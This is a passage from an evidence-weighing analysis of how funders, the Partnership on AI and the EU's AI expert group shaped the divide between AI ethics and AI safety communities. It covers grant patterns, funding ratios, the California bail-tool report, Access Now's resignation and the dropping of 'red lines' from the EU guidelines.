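1. A donor's goal determines what the call for proposals invites.
2. The call determines which projects receive grants.
3. The grants pay for salaries and travel, so some researchers can work on the subject full time and go to meetings about it.
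4. Organisers who need speakers turn to people active in the subject, and many of these are grantees.

The evidence for the first two steps is good at FLI, where a call limited to AGI produced ten grants on AGI. A funder can also influence which eligible projects are chosen. Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money for the 2015 round, and one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy reported in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the ten would have advanced without his support.

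The Initiative mostly did not issue calls for proposals, so people learned about its funding through personal networks. If the director and the staff of the anchor institutions mainly knew people in internet law and algorithmic fairness, those were the people who heard about it.

The third step is more uneven. FLI allowed grantees to spend money on salaries, travel, workshops and conferences. The ACLU of Massachusetts used its $500,000 from the Initiative to hire a policy counsel, who helped it win seven local bans on face surveillance. But Open Philanthropy was surprised that many of FLI's 2015 projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Grants of that size can pay for some trips and part of a salary, but they are unlikely to create many new careers.

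For the last step, names can be traced through FLI's published lists. Just before the Asilomar conference, FLI held a workshop for its 2015 grant recipients, where 25 people gave talks as grant winners. All 25 are also on the main conference's list of 146 attendees, making up about a sixth of the total. In 2019, five of the ten lead researchers from the 2018 grant round were on the programme, four months after their grants were due to start.

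However, the same lists also show people moving in the opposite direction, from conferences to grants. At least 11 of the 25 had been at the 2015 conference, before FLI had any grants to give. Five of the ten lead researchers in the 2018 round had been at Asilomar. Musk spoke at the 2015 conference and made the $10 million pledge afterwards. Funders meet people at conferences whom they may later support, and the grants help to bring those people back. This would keep a forum's membership stable even if its organisers never intended to exclude anyone, and newcomers from another community would need a personal introduction to join.

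FLI didn't strictly need this slower process. It chose the conference topic, sent the invitations and wrote the call, so it could narrow the conference directly. The slower process matters more for a conference like FAccT, where funders affect who has time to write papers but don't pick them.

### Whether the funders led or followed

Perhaps funders only follow communities that have already separated, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The fairness workshop was already an annual event before the Initiative helped pay to expand it. AI safety likewise had its main ideas well before Musk's pledge. Funders also tend to look for people with a record in the subject, so their grants are likely to reflect an existing division.

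Open Philanthropy's review gives this reading some direct support. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the 2015 grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway, and it thought the same was true of at least some of the six policy and strategy grants. But it also identified nine other projects that looked promising and seemed unlikely to have happened without the money. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and said it had low confidence in several of these judgments, but they suggest that the grants changed what some researchers did and merely paid others to continue.

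Grants may also change what researchers call their work more than the work itself. After 2015, Open Philanthropy became more worried about proposals that were presented as AI safety work but continued research the applicants would have done anyway. In its second call for proposals, FLI warned applicants not to repackage an existing programme. Where this happened, counting grants or paper titles would overstate a funder's influence.

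FLI's conferences are harder to explain if funders only followed the division. The distraction complaint was already in print by 2016, yet Crawford attended and spoke at Asilomar in 2017, and so did leading figures from the ACLU and Human Rights Watch. The division was evidently not yet deep enough to keep them away. Two years later FLI had made AGI the subject, and they were not on the programme. FLI explained the change by pointing to what other funders were doing, and did not mention any difficulty in getting the two groups to talk.

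That explanation suggests how funders can widen a gap they did not create. A donor who wants each dollar to achieve as much as possible will look for neglected subjects. If an ethics fund starts paying for work on current systems, a safety-minded donor has less reason to do so and moves toward AGI. Likewise, an ethics donor who sees plenty of safety money has less reason to fund safety. Each decision is sensible, and each donor may be glad that the other exists, as FLI seems to have been. But fewer grants then cover both subjects, and researchers whose work spans the two have to convince a funder that their project is not another funder's responsibility.

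At least at the senior level, people moved easily between AI ethics and AI safety circles, though the grants stayed largely separate. Hoffman, who gave $10 million to the Initiative, spoke at both Asilomar and the 2019 AGI conference. Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, chaired the 2019 panel on whether to build superintelligence, and Hwang chaired one on governance.

### Grants for joint work

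A few grants did pay for work that spanned ethics and safety. The most deliberate, in FLI's first round, gave the ethicist Wendell Wallach $180,000 for three workshops through the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. In the abstract, published in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the organisers complained that people working on safe and beneficial machines were often unaware of efforts in complementary fields, and so missed chances to collaborate and repeated each other's work. They planned to bring the fields together to design joint research projects. This is close to what a mixed forum is for, and it received less than 3% of the round's funding.

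The Initiative supported two organisations with links to the safety community. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence received $252,291, partly for interdisciplinary workshops on how far European data protection law requires algorithms to be interpretable. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) received $250,000 for research on experts' forecasts and public opinion. The two sums make up about 2% of the Initiative's grants. FLI also funded GovAI, giving it $276,000 in 2018.

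The two funders also had researchers in common. Adrian Weller of Cambridge spoke at FLI's 2017 workshop as a grant winner, in the session on teaching AI systems human values. Weller also co-wrote two papers on the Initiative's list of research outputs, one on making machine-learning models interpretable and the other on making their decisions fair. Someone with this record could easily appear as a bridging author in a study of co-authorship, but here the connection came from separate grants for separate subjects, and neither funder had to pay for work that connected them.

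Neither the Initiative's project descriptions nor the titles of FLI's 2018 grants mention fairness and safety researchers working together. FLI did schedule a debate in 2019 on whether "near-term and long-term AI safety efforts" help or compete with each other, but it was a debate within AI safety. The four debaters came from DeepMind, Google Brain, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, and nobody from a fairness conference or a rights group took part.

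### The money since 2024

The Initiative gave away more than two and a half times as much as FLI did in its two grant rounds, although FLI was not the only safety funder at the time. Since then, the balance between the largest funders on each side has shifted heavily toward safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

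The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in October 2025. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, announced that together they would commit $500 million over five years.

| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Humanity AI, yearly average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | Not yet launched | None |
| 2025 | $351 million | $100 million | 3.5 to 1 |
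| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | $100 million | Over 10 to 1 |

The 2025 ratio is somewhat artificial because Humanity AI's members did not plan to begin making grants until that autumn. The two columns also use different accounting. Coefficient Giving counts a grant in the year it commits the money, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. Its 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Humanity AI figure is a five-year pledge spread evenly across the years. The 2026 gap would probably be smaller if it were measured by what recipients spend that year.

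Humanity AI's breadth shifts the ratio in the other direction. Its five areas are democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Some of this work, such as that on automated credit decisions, is AI ethics by any definition, but protecting artists' copyright or improving how schools use AI is further from what a fairness researcher does. If only half of its money went to AI ethics in the narrower sense, the ratio would be about 7 to 1 for 2025 and over 20 to 1 for 2026.

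The table compares two large funders and does not measure the total resources of the two communities. It leaves out company spending, although AI developers employ their own safety researchers and many technology companies have had teams for fairness and responsible AI. It also leaves out government money. Governments support both subjects through research agencies, and some have set up AI safety institutes. Other foundations and individual donors also fund each side.

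The ratio matters less for forums because meetings are cheap compared with research labs. The Initiative helped turn a workshop into FAccT with less than $170,000. Ethics funders can still afford to convene. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in early grants in support of Humanity AI, including $2 million for the London School of Economics to run a global forum on AI and social science. That $2 million is 12 times what the Initiative gave the FAccT organisers. Four of the eight grants MacArthur listed went to organisations that the Initiative had funded years before: AI Now, Data & Society, New America and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

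## The Partnership on AI and the resignation of Access Now

FLI could change the subject of its conferences because it paid for them and chose the guests. At the Partnership on AI, companies and non-profits share that power. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Access Now became a partner in 2019 and resigned in October 2020 with a public letter. Its resignation is relevant to two of the proposed causes of drift, corporate membership and the departure of civil-society groups.

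### How companies and non-profits share control

The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of for-profit and non-profit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. The board originally had six non-profit directors and six from companies, with one each from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and one shared by Google and DeepMind. Because "non-profit" covers universities and foundations as well as advocacy groups, the board could meet this requirement without any rights campaigners, though the ACLU still had a seat at the end of 2025.

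The board approves the Partnership's overall strategy and every new partner, but directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. The Partnership presents this as a safeguard against directors dictating findings when the founding companies' profits are at stake. It probably helps, but it can't help if the strategy leaves out a sensitive subject, because no project will study it.

The founding companies gave the Partnership on AI multi-year grants at the start, and every for-profit partner contributes every year. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general operating support, so a company can't use that money to buy a particular report. The Partnership reports that companies provided 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropy 47%. A company could still stop giving if it disliked the Partnership's direction, and staff who know this may be cautious without being asked.

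When the first large group of non-profits joined the Partnership in May 2017, Benjamin Romano's Xconomy article *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) already questioned how much influence they would have on issues that conflicted with the companies' business interests.

### How consensus removes strong positions

Restrictions on a technology can be placed on a scale from 0, no restriction, to 10, a ban. A company that sells the technology might accept anything up to 4, which would allow for some testing and disclosure. An advocacy group that wants a ban but would settle for less might accept anything from 3 upwards, so the two could agree on a text between 3 and 4. But if the group considers the technology unacceptable under any conditions, it may accept only 10, and then no text satisfies both. Staff can publish a neutral explainer, describe the disagreement,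 or drop the subject.

Either side can block a joint position, but failure to agree hurts campaigners more than vendors. The vendor can keep selling its product, while the campaign group gets nothing it came for and its membership still makes the vendor look open to criticism. Campaigners therefore have more reason to leave, especially when legislators are considering bans and the campaigners could be lobbying them instead.

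Large memberships make this worse. Suppose that staff delete a sentence if any member strongly objects to it, and that each member independently has a 5% chance of objecting. With 35 members, the sentence survives with probability 0.95³⁵, or about 17%. With 100, the probability is below 1%. Even if each member had only a 1% chance of objecting, the sentence would survive 100 members just 37% of the time. A call for more research or more transparency would be much more likely to survive, because few members would object to it.

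The Partnership doesn't give members a veto. Its stated principle is that partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate" its decisions. The filter must therefore be weaker than this arithmetic suggests, and it probably works mostly through drafting, as staff look for wording that most members can tolerate. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that the Partnership rarely discloses which members contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders seldom see this process. One dispute is better documented than most because a participant published some of the emails.

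### The California bail bill

In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10, which was to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained that the law would require every county to use a tool that sorted arrested people into low, medium and high risk of missing court or committing another crime. These tools compare facts about one person, such as past arrests, with the records of many other people. Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed out that someone who missed a court date through illness and came the next day might get the same score as someone who fled. It also warned that arrest records partly reflect where police patrol and whom they choose to stop, so racial bias in policing carries over into the scores.

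California's courts still had to write rules for using the scores. An advisory committee proposed two rules in the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018) and asked for comments by 14 December 2018.

That November, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council. Rodrigo Ochigame described what followed in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame was then a graduate researcher under Joi Ito at the MIT Media Lab, which was a partner.

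Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose using these tools to decide whom to jail before trial, and to reject the technical adjustments meant to make the tools fair. One colleague wrote that the draft seemed to validate the tools by treating bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another worried that groups like MIT and the ACLU gave the Partnership legitimacy by being members, though no non-profit had any power in it.

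The four urged Ito to leave the Partnership. One suggested giving the lab's contribution to groups that did more substantial work on criminal justice. Ito seems to have shared their view of the problem. He told a hedge-fund manager that "they water down stuff we try to say" about algorithms such as bail scores. But the lab stayed and was still on the partner list in 2025.

According to Ochigame, staff responded to the criticism by adding a statement to the final text that many experts think courts can never justly detain someone based on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and argues that it was easy to make because none of the big companies in the Partnership sold bail tools. All five founding companies were in the much larger market for facial recognition.

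The Partnership's own documents make the outcome look stronger than that. The sentence about individual hearings appears almost word for word in its April 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice*. The release also recommends that policymakers either avoid risk assessments altogether in decisions to incarcerate, or find ways to meet ten requirements on matters such as data quality, bias and independent review. Ochigame does not mention this firmer advice.

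In the full *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, the Partnership adds that it does not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten requirements. This amounts to advice against jailing anyone with the help of the tools then available. The Partnership also urges legislatures to compare the tools with other reforms, and not only with biased judges. For example, courts can improve attendance by reminding people to appear.

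The need for consensus did limit the report on the most basic question, which was whether better tools might one day justify detention without an individual hearing. Members could not agree, so the Partnership wrote that "many experts" believe no tool ever could, and cited a statement by 115 civil rights and technology policy groups in a footnote.

Several partners went further in their own comments to the court officials. Human Rights Watch called the tools "inherently flawed" and wanted the rules to ban any tool whose workings were secret. EFF said scores should help decide only the conditions of someone's release, never whether to detain them. In the AI Now Institute's *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), Upturn, Color Of Change and five other groups argued that a judge must ask whether detention is necessary for the particular person, which a score based on other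 people can't show.

The joint report won praise from people who disagreed about the tools. Logan Koepke of Upturn welcomed it and said that, to Upturn's knowledge, no jurisdiction in the United States was close to meeting the ten requirements. Four days after publication, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had led work on putting pretrial risk assessments into use, said it agreed with the report's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). Critics of the tools could read the requirements as a standard that nobody meets, and supporters as a list of improvements to make. This is roughly the result one would expect from a consensus filter.

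It is less clear that companies did the filtering. VentureBeat reported in April 2019 that the text balanced the views of members who thought nobody could remove historical bias from the data against those of members who thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges. The second view isn't specifically corporate, and Ochigame does not name any company that objected to stronger wording. The order of events also fits poorly with a simple story about corporate vetoes, since staff wrote the weak draft and members' criticism made it stronger. Staff may have been anticipating what companies would accept, or they may just have seen bias as a technical problem.

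Ochigame was also a party to the dispute, having volunteered with a prison-abolition group in the coalition that opposed the tools. The emails in the article are good evidence of what people at the lab thought, but weaker evidence of the companies' motives. Ochigame mostly quotes colleagues' opinions of the draft and very little of the draft itself, so it is hard to tell how much the staff changed it.

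Reaching agreement also took time. The report came out more than four months after the deadline for comments. By then the law was on hold, because the bail-bond industry had funded a ballot measure to repeal it.

### Access Now's letter, claim by claim

When Access Now announced that it was joining the Partnership, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that it wanted binding safeguards and ways to enforce accountability. It also had a seat on the European Union's expert group on AI. The Partnership publishes voluntary guidance, so it was never likely to deliver much that was binding.

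About a year later, Access Now resigned. In a polite letter to the Partnership's leaders, it thanked them for "a good learning experience" and made three main complaints.

Access Now said that civil society had less and less of a role in the Partnership, but it gave no examples, and the membership figures don't obviously support the complaint. Non-profits made up more than half of the 80 partners in April 2019 and more than half of over 100 in October 2020, so their number had grown. The complaint is unproven but could still be true, because a group's influence can shrink as membership grows, and a new university partner does not replace a campaigning organisation. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, did not answer it directly in the remarks that VentureBeat published.

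Access Now did not find that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. Lyons replied that the Partnership had had programmes for only two years and that changing an industry takes longer. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI). She also said that work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled fairness internally, but declined to name them.

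These examples were weak, because a company can join a contest to detect fake videos without restricting any of its products, and outsiders cannot check a change at an unnamed company. But Lyons was right that two years was a short time, and later examples are better. The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* timeline records that in 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data-enrichment work, which includes labelling data for AI training. In 2024, 16 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, reported on how they had applied its framework for AI-generated media. All of this was voluntary, and the account is the Partnership's own. These examples make it harder to argue that membership never affects companies, but they fall short of the systematic consultation Access Now wanted.

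**The Partnership would not support a ban on facial recognition.** Access Now favoured red lines and human-rights impact assessments over approaches based on ethics, risk or "sandboxing", which lets companies test products under supervision. It wanted to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's publications could not match this position.

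Lyons did not dispute this. Earlier in 2020 the Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use it. She said the Partnership considered each topic separately to see where it could have the most impact, and would not always be in the best position to take a stance. VentureBeat noted that three members, the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, had led or supported bans, while two others, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known vendors.

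This is the best supported of the three complaints. Events that summer also suggest that campaigners could achieve more elsewhere. During the protests of June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition to American police. This fell well short of a ban, but it was a clearer restriction than anything the Partnership had recommended on the subject. Access Now said it wanted to concentrate on places where governments were open to banning the technology, which seems a reasonable use of a small organisation's time.

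Access Now's resignation letter did not mention AI safety research, superintelligence or extinction. The group disagreed with the companies and objected to a process that could not produce the bans it wanted, so its resignation doesn't show that the Partnership had moved toward AI safety.

### Where the Partnership took a stand

If companies' interests shape which positions the Partnership adopts, it should be firmest about products its founders don't sell. Five issues from 2019 and 2020 fit this pattern fairly well. The middle column is a judgment about the companies' interests.

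| Issue | What the founding companies had at stake | What the Partnership did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk assessment | Little, since none sold these tools | Advised avoiding it in decisions to incarcerate, or meeting ten requirements |
| PATTERN, a tool the federal prison service used to help choose prisoners for early release | Little | Published a paper on why officials should not use it |
| Special visas for AI researchers | Easier recruitment | Urged governments to create them |
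| Facial recognition | Sales, especially for Amazon and Microsoft | Explained the technology and took no position |
| AI and the concentration of power in technology companies | Their own size and market power | Produced no research and formed no steering committee |

The PATTERN row is the most informative because it shows that the Partnership could oppose a specific use of AI outright, as it did some months before Access Now left. A general refusal to tell anyone to stop using a technology therefore doesn't explain why the Partnership did not oppose facial recognition.

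There are explanations other than the companies' interests. Machine-learning researchers can test whether a bail tool is accurate and biased, and most of those the Partnership consulted agreed that existing tools weren't ready. Whether police should be able to identify anyone in a crowd is more a question of rights, so technical expertise does less to settle it. Five issues are also too few to separate the effect of the companies' interests from the effects of other differences between the issues.

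The Partnership also studies its members' main business. In May 2026, AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) described a Partnership study of 13 companies and other providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. The study measured how well they shared usage information and reported incidents, among other practices. Google, Meta and OpenAI all make such models and are partners. But the study was about disclosure, and a company can disclose a great deal without giving up a product. This is close to the 3-to-4 range in the earlier example.

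### From the founding themes to the 2026 programme

Whether the Partnership drifted depends on where it started. Its early membership is clearer evidence than its "Safety-Critical AI" theme that it meant to include both communities. The non-profits that joined by May 2017 included the ACLU, Data & Society and Upturn from AI ethics, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI from AI safety. Xconomy also noticed that several of the Partnership's seven themes closely resembled the principles that FLI's guests had agreed on at Asilomar. The Partnership seems to have been a mixed forum, though safety was probably the smaller part from the beginning.

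In 2018 the Partnership set up four working groups:

- Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability
- Safety-Critical AI
- AI, Labor & the Economy
- Social & Societal

The first group contributed most to the bail report. The safety programme produced SafeLife, a simulated environment for testing whether AI agents avoid unwanted side effects, which is recognisably AI safety research. In 2021 the Partnership also published advice on how researchers should handle findings that others could misuse.

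By 2025 the programme covered a wider range of subjects. The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* groups the year's work under AI agents, "human flourishing", inclusivity and trust, and global policy. By a rough count, it features 14 pieces of work. Eight deal with labour, synthetic media, human relationships, inclusion or the use of AI in businesses. Three deal with the risks and governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The other three cover general AI policy, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

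Although this work looks weighted toward present social effects, the Partnership on AI still has an AI safety programme, while fairness no longer has its own heading. In early 2026 the Partnership's menu listed "Inclusive Research & Design" alongside AI Safety, but a later version keeps AI Safety and drops "Inclusive Research & Design". The change is weak evidence, since staff can move work on inclusion into other programmes, but it doesn't suggest that ethics was pushing safety out.

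The Partnership on AI's safety work has also moved closer to the safety community's interests. In late 2026 the Partnership's home page led with a report on gaps in the records that businesses need to monitor agents, a map of the organisations that check AI systems, and a framework for detecting agents' failures as they happen. Some of this would be useful both to a researcher worried about loss of control and to a bank that wanted its customer-service agent to stop making mistakes.

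Some of this change came from the technology. AI agents were not widely used in 2018, so any organization that kept up with the field would have added work on them. Safety research also grew across AI over those years. The Partnership's plan for 2027 to 2031 returns partly to social questions, focusing on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. Together, these changes do not show a lasting move toward either community.

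There is better evidence of a move toward companies that use AI. None of the four original working groups was specifically for them. In 2025 the Partnership set up an Enterprise AI Steering Committee, which gives businesses guidance on using AI responsibly, and "Enterprise AI" is now its own programme. Mastercard joined that year. In February 2026 the Partnership announced a forum on enterprise AI with the bank JPMorganChase. This kind of work can serve fairness, safety or neither.

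### Which funders paid for which work

An older governance page of the Partnership on AI lists six philanthropic funders: Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan. Luminate and Knight also funded the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. None of the six is known mainly for work on existential risk, so a programme heavy on labour, media and inclusion roughly fits their interests.

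The prediction is hard to test because the Partnership lists these foundations without saying which programmes each supported, and because large companies might well prefer the same subjects. For example, advice on labelling AI-generated images suits both a foundation that cares about journalism and a company that wants an agreed standard.

Two more recent announcements give slightly more detail. In December 2024 the Partnership and Microsoft launched a fund to support a new group of AI experts, so at least some corporate money has had a specific purpose. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, the group of ten American foundations. The announcement mentions work on how employees can steer AI, how to help people tell what is authentic, and how to assess new technologies such as agents early in their development. The last of these could easily appeal to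 a safety funder, but the Partnership was describing its general work and did not say how it would divide the money.

### Who left and who joined after 2020

Other prominent rights groups also left. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, EFF and Human Rights Watch as members in October 2020, but none is on the 2025 partner list. Of the three members that VentureBeat named as supporters of facial-recognition bans, only the ACLU remains. The lists don't include reasons for leaving, so the other groups may have left for different reasons than Access Now.

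The dates are uncertain too. An undated list on the Partnership on AI's old website includes EFF but not Access Now, Amnesty or Human Rights Watch. But Facebook and Google, both founding companies, are also missing from it, so a missing name is weak evidence that an organization was not a member when the list was made.

Of the 17 non-profits that Xconomy listed as members in May 2017, 14 were still partners in 2025. The three missing were EFF, Human Rights Watch and the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. All seven founding companies were also still there, counting Google and DeepMind separately, but only two of the eight other companies, Intel and Sony, remained. Non-profits were therefore much more likely to stay than companies outside the founding group. The losses in civil society were concentrated among well-known campaigning organisations, whose opposition a company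 would probably notice most.

Non-profits kept joining the Partnership on AI after 2020, though the best-known rights organisations became scarcer among its members. In May 2022 it added the Associated Press and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, among others. Later arrivals include the Omidyar Network, the British think tank Demos and Responsible AI UK. Many of the newcomers are funders, news organisations or research bodies, but the 2025 list also includes advocacy groups that were not on the older one, such as Data Privacy Brazil and TechEquity Collaborative.

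The Partnership's 2025 list still includes organisations from both research communities. The ACLU, AI Now, Data & Society and Upturn are on it, as are FLI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human preferences. The newer partners include the Korea AI Safety Institute and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. If the fight over extinction risk after 2023 had split the Partnership, some of these names would probably be missing.

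A membership list doesn't show how much each member takes part, however. The ACLU and the Center for Human-Compatible AI could both belong for years without working on the same text. Smaller groups may struggle even to attend. After its July 2026 forum in Geneva, the Partnership acknowledged in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) that meetings on AI governance, including its own, are often prohibitive for civil society because they are concentrated in expensive, hard-to-reach cities.

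## The European Commission's expert group on AI, 2018 to 2019

Access Now also had a seat on an expert group that advised the European Commission, the European Union's executive. The group's mix of companies, academics and campaigners resembled the Partnership's, but the Commission proposes EU laws, so this group's advice might become law. The Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. Some members wanted the guidelines to rule out certain uses of AI, while others wanted a warning about AI far more advanced than any that existed. The final guidelines, published in April 2019, disappointed both sets of members.

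### Who the members were

The Commission chose 52 members, 30 men and 22 women, from about 500 applicants, according to AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions and held one of the group's original seats.

Industry held about half the seats. *No red lines*, a 2019 report by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, counted 23 people from companies and three from industry associations. It also counted ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and only four experts in ethics.

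Later counts differ, partly because the Commission replaced members who left. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 people, probably everyone who ever served, including 26 who represented business and six who represented civil society. Thierry Breton (2022), then the EU's internal market commissioner, told the European Parliament that the final 50 members included 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. On both counts, industry outnumbered civil society by about four to one.

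The Commission had planned for more civil-society experts and fewer from companies, according to internal documents cited by EUobserver. Breton said the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors because its work went well beyond ethics. That is a fair reason to consult many companies about investment, but the same experts also wrote the ethics guidelines.

AI ethics was clearly represented in the group by Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, and the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi. The clearest representative of AI safety was FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists among the first members. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger fits neither camp, since he led the work on banning present uses of AI but also wanted the guidelines to cover machines that might become conscious.

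It is debatable whether the Commission meant to create a mixed forum. In its announcement, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), it asked for advice on "mid-and long-term challenges", which might mean only the next decade. Still, both communities were represented in the group, and its first public draft took up questions from both.

### How red lines became "critical concerns"

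Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines. They drew up a list over several workshops. According to Klöver and Fanta, it included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

The list appeared in an early draft, which leaked. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a law firm's summary, that draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", on uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The version that the group published on 18 December 2018, the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), instead has a section on "critical concerns". That section covers the same four subjects but says that members "did not reach agreement" on how far those subjects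 raise concerns.

The red lines were therefore gone before the public consultation began, and the more than 500 people who commented on the draft can't have caused their removal. A reader who compares only the December and April texts would miss this change, the most important one.

The April text became firmer in one respect. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a new passage on trade-offs between principles. It calls some fundamental rights "absolute", gives human dignity as an example, and adds that a system with no ethically acceptable trade-off "should not proceed in that form". Taken literally, this contradicts what Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta, that the document had "no more non-negotiable ethical principles". But the passage doesn't name any use of AI that would violate human dignity, so a company selling facial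 recognition could decide that its own product was fine.

Weapons are a partial exception. Petitjean reported in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* that the final text backed the European Parliament's call for a binding international agreement to ban lethal autonomous weapons. This is close to a red line, although governments would have to draw it.

### Metzinger's charge against industry

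The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former Nokia executive who also sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Industry members then gave an ultimatum, which Metzinger recalled to EUobserver as "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving".

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta.

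Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side, and the exact words of the ultimatum come from Metzinger's memory. But they agree on who pushed for the removal, and the leaked draft confirms that there was something to remove. This is better evidence of corporate pressure than anything in the Partnership's dispute over bail tools. The companies weren't completely united, though, since Bergmann of Zalando had helped write the list.

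Companies also seem to have had more success keeping text out of the document than adding it. Google's representative proposed copying in part of Google's ethics guidelines. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told EUobserver that the proposal made people angry because of what Google did in practice, and the group refused.

Metzinger made a broader accusation of "ethics washing", meaning that industry uses ethical debate to put off regulation. The group's decision to stop discussing laws in November 2018 fits this accusation well. Members feared that they wouldn't finish the guidelines in time, and Klöver and Fanta point out that the delay suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the Commission had set the deadline, and 52 people had nine months to write the guidelines while also preparing a second report, so they might well have fallen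 behind without anyone intending it.

### The passage on advanced AI

The last critical concern in the December draft was about systems that did not exist. The draft gives three examples: AI with subjective experience, AI that reaches its own moral judgements and acts on them, and general AI that keeps improving itself without supervision. A footnote raises a central worry in AI safety, that self-improving AI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

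The draft said that such outcomes might be very unlikely but very harmful, and recommended little more than spending money to reduce the uncertainty about them. Even so, it described the passage as "highly controversial" among members. Klöver and Fanta found that by April these systems appeared only in a footnote, which said that some members saw them as possible long-term risks and many others thought them unrealistic.

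The mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not adopt. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he shares Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his verdict that the guidelines' substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed".

Industry doesn't seem to have been the main cause this time. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi, both academics who worked on ethics, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, writes that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting, and that the dividing lines "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether these particular systems were a real risk.

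Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's research group at Oxford, and Google appointed him to a short-lived advisory council in 2019. He told EUobserver that funders did not influence this work. Companies may have had some indirect influence, but the threat can be explained without it. Many academics without such funding also thought that general AI was science fiction, and the public comments on the draft were just as divided.

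The companies and the two academics used the same tactic. The group's rules called for consensus and allowed a vote only if consensus failed, so even two people who were willing to walk out had a lot of power. Supporters of red lines would probably have struggled in a vote too, because a proposal that needed more than half of the 52 votes would have failed if all 26 industry members had opposed it.

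### The case for the compromise

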